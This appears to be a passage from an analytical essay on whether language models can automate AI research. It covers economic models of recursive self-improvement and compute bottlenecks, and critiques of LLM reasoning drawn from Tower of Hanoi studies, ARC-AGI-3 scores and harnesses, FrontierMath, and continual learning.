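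eggsyntax raised the chance that LLMs would reach 85% by themselves before hybrid systems did only from 10% to 20%. Six weeks later, the o3 preview scored 87.5%. It made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which may not count as an LLM working by itself, and the run exceeded the public leaderboard's cost limit. On a generous reading, though, o3 had done something that eggsyntax still thought unlikely after revising every estimate upwards.

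In *General Reasoning in LLMs*, eggsyntax later reported finding no fundamental limit in the architecture and declared the question settled well enough to stop working on it. The new estimates were 85% that LLMs, including reasoning models, will contribute meaningfully to AI research, and 80% that they will reach AGI, in the sense of doing most cognitive tasks as well as most people can. If any system that reaches AGI can also contribute to AI research, these figures imply a 94% chance that LLMs will reach AGI if they contribute meaningfully to research. That is very confident, given that the experiments didn't test continual learning or the choice of research questions. Both estimates assume that progress continues as expected, without a shortage of data or computing power. Neither has a date, so someone could accept both and still expect AGI to take decades.

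## 2025 and 2026: formal models of AI research feeding on itself

Suppose LLMs not only contribute to AI research, as eggsyntax predicts, but end up doing all of it. The pace of progress would jump as soon as a laboratory had many more researchers, but it might not keep rising, because able researchers also use up the easy discoveries faster. In 1995 the economist Charles Jones published a model of innovation in which progress depends on both research effort and the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In 2025 and 2026 several groups adapted models of this kind to AI.

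### How long each doubling takes

Let *S* be the level of software, meaning how much work a fixed stock of chips can do, and let *R* be all the research effort so far. The simplest model assumes that

S = R^r,

where r is the returns to research. To double *S*, *R* has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. If AI does all the research, doubling *S* also doubles the number of digital researchers, so the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times the work but has twice the workforce. It takes

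2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last one. The table assumes that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |
| 1 | The same | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | 2.1 months | 3.1 years |

The three cases are hard to tell apart at first. Three doublings take about 22 months if r is 0.8 and 16 months if r is 1.2, and a change in staff or chips could easily produce that difference.

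If r stayed at 1.2, software would double infinitely many times within 55 months. This can't happen, because a fixed stock of chips can do only so much work, however good the software is. As software nears that limit, r must fall towards zero, and progress slows once r drops below 1. Three-month training runs would also keep software from doubling every two months, unless researchers found a way to shorten them.

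### Estimates of r

The best-known attempt to measure r for AI is *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, published by the research organisation Forethought. Eth and Davidson estimated r from the record of human research, since the same r should apply when AI does the work. If the number of researchers grows by a steady percentage each year, cumulative effort eventually grows at the same rate, so r is roughly the growth rate of software efficiency divided by that of the research workforce. For example, the median efficiency gain across many kinds of algorithm was 28% a year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year, which makes r about 4.

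That was their roughest estimate. The others came from Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (finding the best plan under fixed constraints) | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |

Eth and Davidson thought image recognition was the most relevant of these, although its estimates of r ranged from 0.8 to 2.4. They then adjusted for improvements that the estimates omit. Better scaffolds and further training after the first stage might raise r by up to a factor of two, and new abilities, as opposed to old ones achieved with less computing power, might raise it by another factor of two. This gave them a best guess of 1 to 4. But computing power had grown throughout the period, and the extra experiments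 it allowed may explain some of the software progress. They therefore lowered their guess to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where hardware is fixed.

At the bottom of that range, each doubling takes twice as long as the last. At the top, it takes about 0.7 times as long. The estimate therefore leaves open whether progress would accelerate. The adjustments are judgements, and they are as large as most of the differences between the measurements. The measurements are also flawed, because a count of researchers ignores changes in how good they are. Most of the data concern the computing power needed to train a system, but the number of digital researchers depends on the power needed to run one. Growing hardware also repeatedly let researchers look for algorithms at scales nobody had yet explored, which a laboratory with fixed hardware could not do.

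Later estimates haven't settled the matter. For language models, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill at Epoch AI put r at 1.89, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21. Davidson and Thomas Houlden at Forethought put it at 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6.

Software could still improve quickly in the first year if r is below 1. Eth and Davidson give an example in which r is 0.7 and full automation has cut the first doubling to one month. The next doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about thirtyfold in under a year. They compare this, very roughly, with the recent yearly gain from software, better chips and higher spending combined. Davidson and Houlden's simulations in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* suggest that progress over one year could easily be more than 3 times as fast as recent AI progress and might be more than 10 times as fast,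 but would not be 30 times as fast without a new paradigm. They measure overall progress, which includes hardware as well as software, and treat three years of it as equal to six years of software progress. By that measure, Leopold Aschenbrenner's decade of algorithmic progress in one year would be about 5 times as fast as recent progress.

### Adding chips to the loop

AI progress could still accelerate if the software loop is weak, because AI could also improve the supply of chips. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) analyse three loops, which they expect AI to automate in the order shown. Each row gives the chance of acceleration if the loops above it are also running.

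| Loop | What AI does | Main delay | Chance of acceleration | Further growth before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improves algorithms, data and scaffolds | About 3 months to train a model | 50% | 13 orders of magnitude |
| Chip technology | Designs better chips and ways of making them | Many months to produce the new chips in bulk | 75% | 6 more |
| Chip production | Uses robots to build and run more factories | Years to build a factory | 90% | 5 more |

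The chances are higher further down the table partly because the returns look better. By their estimate, each past doubling of research into hardware has led to about five doublings of the computing power that a dollar buys. In chip production, twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, so the returns are about 1 even if the robots don't improve, and higher if they do. Scarce raw materials could lower the returns, although new technology has so far more than made up for scarcity.

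These are the authors' judgements, and they leave out regulation, war and other human obstacles. The wider loops also need abilities that software research doesn't. Chip companies rely on specialist knowledge that engineers pass on in person, and progress in robotics has been relatively slow. If only the wider loops are strong enough, progress would probably accelerate later and less suddenly, and it would depend on firms in several countries. That is closer to what Robin Hanson expected in 2008 than to the single project Eliezer Yudkowsky expected.

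### The work that stays human

All these calculations assume that AI can do the whole research job. If it can do only part of the job, the speed-up is

1 ÷ ((1 − a) + a/m),

where *a* is the share of research work that AI does and *m* is how many times faster it does that share. If AI does 80% of the work ten times as fast, research goes about 3.6 times as fast. If the 80% becomes instantaneous, *a/m* vanishes and the speed-up is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5 times. Better software can't raise it any further, whatever r is. The ceiling rises to 20 times when AI can do 95% of the work and to 100 times when it can do 99%.

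General reasoning matters in these economic models because an LLM that handles only familiar kinds of problem might get stuck at automating 80% of research tasks, and the loop would then give a one-off speed-up instead of sustained acceleration. Each further gain in generality matters more than the last, since going from 80% to 90% doubles the ceiling on the speed-up and going from 90% to 95% doubles it again.

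The formula assumes that extra automated work can't make up for scarce human work at all. In practice it may help a little, as when a team with too few good ideas tests many mediocre ones. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which is 0 when one input can't make up for another and rises as substitution gets easier. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, derives a more general ceiling of

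(1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With 80% of the work automated, this again gives 5 when σ is 0 and about 62 when σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses.

In Tadepalli's model, progress accelerates only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough. Efficiency is the amount of automated research that a given stock of chips can do, and capability is the share of tasks that AI can do. If capability stalls, the tasks still left to humans limit progress, and if efficiency stalls, automating more tasks only spreads the same digital researchers over more of them. Efficiency and capability each have their own version of r, and both have to exceed 1.

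Nobody has a full list of research tasks, so Tadepalli estimated capability from METR's time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. The horizon had doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli assumed that a model can do every task up to some length and none beyond it, and that research work is spread across task lengths the same way as METR's test tasks. On these assumptions, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work humans still do. If humans start with 20% of the work, their share falls to 8% after one doubling and about 3% after two.

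The central estimates were 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency. Tadepalli then varied the inputs at random within their plausible ranges, and both values exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 trials. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion. Efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the trials.

I. J. Good's critics might have expected the reverse, with the hardest human skills limiting progress. But the high figure for capability depends on treating a task's length as its difficulty. An experienced researcher may take ten minutes to decide which of two experiments to run, and under Tadepalli's assumption any AI that can do ten-minute tasks can make that decision. If LLMs lack research judgement, the human share could stop shrinking while time horizons keep doubling. An AI that chooses research directions better than any human is important in the scenario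 *AI 2027*, but the formal model can represent it only as a gain in efficiency.

The efficiency estimate is uncertain because its four sources give yearly gains ranging from about 9% to more than threefold. Dividing each gain by the growth of laboratory staff gives values of r between 0.1 and 1.4.

### Can thinking replace experiments?

Tadepalli counts only the chips that run digital researchers, which leaves out the compute bottleneck on experiments. A standard way to model that bottleneck combines research labour *L* and experimental compute *K*, both set to 1 at the start, into research output *Y*:

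Y = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

σ measures how easily labour and compute replace each other. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows. If compute is fixed at 1, output can therefore never exceed 2^(σ/(1 − σ)). The table shows output for different amounts of labour.

| Elasticity | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
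|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | No limit |

A modest change in the elasticity therefore turns a minor speed-up into an enormous one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses the middle case, 0.83, to illustrate the problem. In 2024, Aschenbrenner guessed that a millionfold increase in research effort would speed up progress tenfold, which corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.77.

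The assumption of equal weights also matters, and it can hold at only one moment in a laboratory's history. Suppose the elasticity is 0.5 and the weights are equal for a laboratory with 1,000 researchers, so that unlimited labour would double its output. If the weights had also been equal when it had one researcher and the same chips, adding the other 999 would have less than doubled its output. In reality, more researchers would add a great deal to the output of an understaffed laboratory but little to that of one with too few chips. The ceiling therefore depends on how short of researchers laboratories are when automation arrives, as well as on the elasticity.

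*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) was the first attempt to estimate the elasticity from company data. Whitfill and Wu reasoned that if a company can easily substitute compute for labour, it will buy much more compute per employee when compute becomes cheaper relative to wages. An elasticity of 2 means that a 1% rise in wages relative to the price of compute goes with a 2% rise in compute per employee. They assembled 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

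Their baseline estimate of the elasticity was 2.58, which would mean that extra labour readily makes up for scarce compute. In a second version, the useful input was the number of experiments near the size of the largest current models. Such experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though computation became cheaper. The estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in this model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

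The gap between these results matters because if the elasticity is above 1, progress accelerates whenever r is above 1. If the elasticity is below 1, fixed compute eventually caps research effort, and progress could accelerate only if each discovery made the next ones so much easier to find that a fixed human staff could have set off an explosion unaided. Whitfill and Wu consider that fairly implausible.

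Neither estimate deserves much confidence. The companies don't publish their research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption keeps the number of frontier-sized experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. Epoch AI later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10% to final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't matter if it were the same every year, but nobody outside the companies knows how the ratio changed. The baseline result is also fragile, because it fell to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculated compute prices differently. They call this qualitatively similar, although it changes the inputs from substitutes to complements. With equal weights, that elasticity gives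 a ceiling of about 300 times, which might hardly matter in practice.

Much of the disagreement is about how large experiments need to be. Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. If an efficient method let a laptop train a model like GPT-3, every researcher with a laptop could run experiments at that scale. But the same method would let the laboratory train a bigger frontier model on its main cluster, so a researcher who needs experiments near the frontier would be no better off. Eth and Davidson also note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage like this gives a one-time increase in the number of useful experiments. To remove the bottleneck, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small experiments.

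Eth and Davidson also argue, like Aschenbrenner, that digital researchers would waste less compute on each experiment. They add that research could focus on scaffolds and prompts, which need little compute. These are good reasons to expect more progress from each chip, but they don't show that the gains would continue without limit.

Economists associated with Epoch AI have raised related objections. In a 2025 essay, Ho and Whitfill named compute for experiments as a possible bottleneck and said in the title that the debate needs experiments. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Epoch AI's Phil Trammell, suggest an experiment in which a laboratory would give its teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and compare their progress. A cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

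Trammell's own objection is that some research has to happen in sequence. His July 2026 report for Epoch AI, listed in the references of *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), is about how limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. If each result determines the next question, a thousand researchers can't do in a day what one does in a thousand days. Historical estimates of r already include some of this effect, because the human workforce was growing during the period they cover, but they may not include enough, since no human field has multiplied its workforce by a thousand overnight. Digital researchers could partly avoid the limit by thinking faster instead of increasing in number. Eth and Davidson mention doing a month's thinking in a day, though that would not make experiments finish any sooner.

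Some past progress in algorithms may also depend on scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of model with and without particular innovations. Tadepalli reports that the team accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023, and that all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on how much compute the model uses. If this dependence is inherent to algorithmic progress, better algorithms will bring little once compute stops growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest instead that researchers looked for methods that work at large scale because they expected to have more compute each year. Researchers with a fixed stock of chips would look for other methods, but the existing data can't show how much they would find.

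### Was the loop strong enough in 2026?

The estimates so far describe what would happen after AI takes over most or all of the research. Cunningham and colleagues asked in September 2026 whether the loop was already sustaining itself while humans still did much of the work. Their calculation has three links.

1. Research effort makes algorithms more efficient.
2. More efficient algorithms produce more capable AI from the same training compute.
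3. More capable AI adds to research effort.

Each link has a strength, roughly the percentage by which its output rises when its input rises by 1%. If the three strengths multiply to more than 1, progress accelerates even with a fixed number of staff and chips.

For the first link, they took estimates that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year, which gives a strength of 1. For the second, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by about 2.7 (the constant *e*) is associated with a gain of roughly 6.5 points, and they assumed that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. They found almost no direct evidence on the third link, so they calculated how strong it would have to be. The result was 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would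 have to raise research effort by about 15%.

They then roughly estimated the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. By 2026, Anthropic's engineers were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity, or about 9% per point. The loop was not yet strong enough to sustain itself, which would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. With these inputs, and with staff and chips held fixed, each doubling of algorithmic efficiency would take about 35% longer than the last.

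This is compatible with METR's finding that Anthropic had roughly doubled its rate of progress, because a loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify growth in staff and chips. Better models also bring in revenue that buys more chips and data, which creates further loops. Cunningham and colleagues show that these can push the total above 1 even when the software loop alone is below 1.

The fourfold figure is probably too high, as they acknowledge, because it comes from the engineers' own impressions. Labour is also only one input to research, so even a true fourfold gain in productivity would raise total research effort by less. Both points strengthen the conclusion that the loop was too weak.

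A higher estimate of the first link's strength could reverse this result. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 estimate by Ho that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, compared with the threefold they used. If research inputs still triple each year, the first link's strength is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to roughly 7% a point, below their estimate of 9%. But research inputs may have begun to grow faster too, which would weaken the first link and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had risen a hundredfold in six months.

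The 9% is also an average over more than a year. As an invented example, suppose productivity rose to 1.5 times its original level over the first 10 points, then to 4 times its original level over the last 6. The average would be the same, but the recent gain would be about 16% a point, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the link has in fact been getting stronger, and they don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

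## 2025 and 2026: what language models were still said to lack

In the growth models, an AI that stalls after automating 80% of research tasks can make research at most about five times as fast, unless automated work can substitute for the remaining tasks. By 2025 critics had four main reasons to expect LLMs to stall. They argued that LLMs make mistakes in long exact reasoning, can't cope with unfamiliar environments, don't have new ideas, and learn nothing lasting once their training ends.

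### Long, exact reasoning

In June 2025, *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), reported that reasoning models broke down completely on puzzles with very simple rules. It used four puzzles that could be made longer without changing the rules. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one of three pegs to another, one disc at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 5 discs take 31 moves, 8 take 255 and 10 take 1,023. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of coloured checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river, and stacking blocks.

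Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size and could write up to 64,000 tokens, and a simulator checked every move. On the smallest puzzles, ordinary LLMs did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, which differed between models, both kinds scored close to zero.

Two other findings looked worse for reasoning models than the collapse. As the puzzles approached the size at which the models failed, the models began to write less reasoning, although most had plenty of tokens left. And when Shojaee and colleagues put the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt, the models failed at about the same point as before. Gary Marcus noted in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* (Communications of the ACM) that Herbert Simon had solved this puzzle with AI in 1957. If the new models couldn't solve it, he wrote, their chances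 of reaching AGI seemed "truly remote".

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a rebuttal that Lawsen says Claude Opus mostly wrote, appeared within days. It pointed out that some of the river puzzles were impossible. In these puzzles each actor has an agent, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own is present. If the boat holds three people, six or more pairs cannot all cross. Shojaee and colleagues had tested such cases and counted every answer as a failure.

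In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro only solvable versions of the river puzzle, and it reliably got 100 pairs across in a boat for four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs in a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work. So Lawsen was right about the impossible cases, but they don't explain the whole result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had also failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle that takes only 11 moves, although it could solve a Tower of Hanoi that takes 31. Shojaee and colleagues suspected that the web contains few worked examples of the river puzzle. If so, the failure reflected a lack of general reasoning more than an inability to carry out long solutions.

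Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of tokens. At about 10 tokens a move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 discs but not for 13. Most models failed before they reached nine, however, so the limit can't have stopped them. Lawsen suggested that they had cut their answers short, and quoted one that wrote it would stop "to avoid making this too long". Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested this by asking Gemini for only a few moves at a time, starting from wherever its last answer had left the discs. It still failed at around eight discs. Two copies of Gemini taking turns did worse and often moved discs back and forth without making progress.

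When Lawsen asked several models for a program that would print the solution for 15 discs, they nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. He ran only a few trials, and the models may have memorized the program, since it is a standard exercise for students. But the result still weakens Marcus's argument. Marcus conceded that many people also fail with eight discs, but said this is why people invented computers. An LLM that writes a program is using a computer for the same purpose. LLMs are not at much of a disadvantage on this puzzle compared with a skilled person who has paper, a computer and time.

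The models seemed to know the method but couldn't carry it out by hand. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) studied this gap in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* with a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number between −99 and 99. They then named words one at a time, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

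If a model gets each step right with probability *p* and never corrects a mistake, it has an even chance of completing

ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*

steps. An accuracy of 99% gives 69 steps, and 99.9% gives 693. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, used similar arithmetic in 2023 to argue that errors in LLMs inevitably build up. But the formula also means that a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy can make tasks ten times as long feasible.

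Real models did worse than the formula predicts, because their accuracy fell as the task went on. Qwen3-32B was almost perfect on the first word but had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15. When Sinha and colleagues planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns, the models made more new mistakes, and bigger models were no more resistant. The planted mistakes did not have this effect on reasoning models. When the whole task came in a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't complete even four steps without writing out its working. Its reasoning version, R1, completed over 100 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet completed 432, and GPT-5 completed more than 2,100.

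Scaffolds can extend this much further. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 discs, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. Their scaffold asks an LLM for one move at a time and shows it only what it needs for that move. It repeats each request until one answer is *k* votes ahead of every other, and it ignores badly formatted answers because they are more likely to be wrong. If the LLM is right with probability *p* and has only one wrong answer to choose from, the right answer wins with probability

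pᵏ ÷ (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

With *p* at 99%, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, which gives a 34% chance of a perfect run. A lead of four votes raises the chance to about 99%. Small LLMs without reasoning training were good enough.

Compounding errors are therefore manageable if someone can divide the task into small steps and the most common answer to each step is right. Meyerson and colleagues specified the steps themselves, and they describe finding the best division automatically as an open question. A research project doesn't come divided into steps, and if most copies of a model make the same mistake, voting will select the wrong answer.

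### Games without instructions

Chollet's ARC tests focus on the other part of general reasoning, coping with novelty. ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, keeps the coloured grids of ARC-AGI-1 but combines several rules in one puzzle. In that year's competition, which limited computing power, the winner among 1,455 teams scored 24.03%, according to *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). The largest commercial models soon scored far higher. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (July 2026) reported a score of 90.4% for that model, close to the best earlier scores.

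ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple games. The player gets no instructions and isn't told the goal (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). In an invented example, one action moves a square, another flips a shape, and the level ends when the shape matches an outline in the corner. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting and watching what changes, then apply them to harder levels.

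Untrained people solved all 135 games, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. For each level, ARC Prize takes the number of actions needed by the second-best of ten first-time human players, divides it by the number the AI needed, and squares the result. An AI that takes twice as many actions as the human scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Taking fewer actions than the human earns no extra credit. A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that the AI won only one game in a hundred.

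Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, records most of the scores between the launch and the summer.

| Model | ARC-AGI-3 score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (best at launch, March 2026) | 0.37% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% |

The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that ARC Prize studied 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to find out why they failed. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes almost opposite weaknesses in the two models. In one game, Opus 4.7 wrongly concluded early on that it was looking at a timer and spent its moves acting on that theory. In another, GPT-5.5 identified that the game involved mirror images but kept considering whether it was Tetris, Frogger or Pong. Models in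 eggsyntax and ncase's Numberwang experiment had also clung to bad hypotheses or settled on one too soon. By July this had begun to change. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 translated games into algebra and worked out equations for reflections by itself.

ARC Prize and Duke University found evidence against another possible explanation for the early scores, that the models couldn't read the grids properly. Using a scaffold that people had written for a particular game, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on that game, so it could evidently see what was happening. It scored 0% on an unfamiliar game. Perception may matter more for smaller systems. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026), subtitled *Perception, Not Planning, Governs ARC-AGI-3*, describes an entry to the offline competition, where each program has one chip, nine hours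 and no internet access.

### One model, two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two official scores for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%. The scores differ because each test used a different harness, the scaffold that connects a model to the test.

- In the Standard harness, the model can carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, but its reasoning disappears after each action.
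- The Provider Adapter keeps the model's reasoning from one action to the next, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the record gets too long, it compresses the older part, which is called compaction.

A person playing under the first arrangement would forget everything after each move except what they had written down. They might write "the red square moves left" but omit three theories they had already ruled out, because these didn't seem worth noting, and then have to rule them out again. The costs fit this explanation, since the higher-scoring run cost about $19,000 and the other about $26,000. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that where Astra succeeded with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter. Astra still scored 96.7% with the adapter when its reasoning effort was set to "none", far above its score in the Standard harness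 at maximum effort.

OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% when OpenAI kept its reasoning and turned on compaction, compared with the official 7.8%. That would be nearly a fivefold rise, but OpenAI's title claims a threefold one, so the two figures probably come from different sets of games.

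Chollet responded that he objects to harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge about it, but accepts general settings that every customer can use, as long as the developer reports them and their cost. This distinction seems right. The Duke scaffold contained people's knowledge of one game and was useless on another, so the people who wrote it deserve much of the credit for the 97.1%. The adapter contains no knowledge of any game. It only lets the model remember its own thoughts, which nobody would count as outside help for a human player.

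Astra's lower score, 62.7%, is still the better one for comparing models, because it came from the same harness as GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. That rise is already large. Many people, including TNW by its own admission, instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The higher score is more relevant for forecasting what AI systems will be able to do, because a company that wants research done will use whatever settings work best. At the end of October, the news site EconoTimes (2026) still reported Astra's two scores unchanged.

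Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. This is strong but not conclusive evidence against the claim that LLMs cannot adapt to anything unlike their training data. ARC Prize has published 25 demonstration games, and a developer could generate thousands of similar ones for training. The games also respond immediately to every action and show when the player has won, whereas a researcher exploring an unfamiliar problem may wait weeks for a result and then not know whether it is progress.

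### New ideas

When GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, Alberto asked how a model that could tackle unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős could do so badly at games that ordinary people beat without much difficulty. The harness was part of the reason. His question also shows that mathematics, which two years earlier had been a standard example of what LLMs couldn't do, had become the standard example of what they could.

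FrontierMath is a collection of original problems that mathematicians wrote for Epoch AI, with answers that a computer can check. The hardest group, Tier 4, is meant to resemble research. When Epoch launched it in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version, after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Three months later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 98% on Tier 4.

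But someone already knows the answer to each of these problems, so even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model can discover something. Unsolved problems are a better test. OpenAI said in July that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a question from the 1970s about networks. The conjecture is that if a network stays in one piece no matter which single link is removed, it has a set of closed loops that together use every link exactly twice. OpenAI mentioned the result in passing, to show how odd the model's ARC score was. OpenAI also says that Astra has helped to solve long-standing open problems.

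These are a company's claims about its own products, and how well supported they are depends on how the proofs were checked. A proof that only its author has read may contain a subtle mistake, and LLMs are good at writing arguments that look right. Specialists can read the proof, but this may take months. The strongest check is to write the proof in a formal language such as Lean, where a small program verifies that each line follows from earlier ones, regardless of whether a person or an LLM found the proof. People then only need to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the original conjecture and that the proof assumes nothing extra.

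Formal checking also answers part of a broader objection. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) argued that people supply the intelligence they see in LLMs, as when a scientist asks an LLM for ideas, picks the one good suggestion from a list, and credits the model with the discovery. In one reported success, he thought, the scientists had done 90% of the work by choosing a problem that they knew was ready to be solved. With a formal proof, nobody has to pick out the good suggestion, because the program accepts or rejects the proof without anyone's judgement. But people still choose the problem. They posed the cycle double cover conjecture and decided that it was important, and a conjecture states exactly what has to be proved, so proving one doesn't test research judgement.

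Ruthenis had partly allowed for these results. In early 2025 he wrote that he mostly expected models to beat FrontierMath by the end of that year, and that this wouldn't mean much. His date was too early for Tier 4. He also wrote that if AI solved mathematics as a whole, it might invalidate the rest of his predictions, but he didn't define what that would involve. Proofs of several famous conjectures would be a serious problem for his view that LLMs can solve only problems very similar to those in their training data, since nobody had published a solution to imitate. A defender of that view could still say that the proofs combine known techniques, but so do most proofs by human mathematicians.

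### Learning on the job

The last objection is that LLMs don't improve with experience. Dwarkesh Patel made the best-known case for it in 2025. When an LLM helps him write an essay, its first suggestions are bad, so he rewrites them and explains what was wrong. The suggestions improve after a few paragraphs, but what the model learned about his taste is lost when the session ends. An employee may be of little use in the first month and very valuable after a year because of thousands of such corrections. Patel compared using an LLM to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel later that year that one can't simply tell an LLM something and expect it to remember.

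Training sets the model's adjustable numbers, and ordinary use doesn't change them. Anything the model learns later has to fit into its context, the text it can read at one time. In *Large Language Models Are General — But Not That General*, Andrew Ng describes how companies make up for this. If a model is poor at using a web browser, engineers build simulated websites for it to practise on. If it knows too little about some branch of finance, they collect and clean more data on it. People learn such things from far less text and practice. Ng suggests that continuous learning from feedback may be one reason, though he admits that nobody fully understands how people do it. He still expects rapid progress through many years of this piecemeal work.

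Continual learning matters more for research than for most of the tests described so far. A research project can last a year, and much of what a researcher learns, such as which results look suspicious or which methods tend to fail, is hard to put into words. An LLM that starts afresh each session would have to recover this knowledge from its notes.

Defenders of LLMs reply that notes may be enough. A model's context can hold hundreds of pages, and models do learn within it, as Patel's own example shows. A company can keep a file of instructions for each project, let the model search old conversations, or use compaction when a session gets too long. It can also train the next version of the model on records of the last one's work, which makes the lessons permanent, though only every few months rather than every night.

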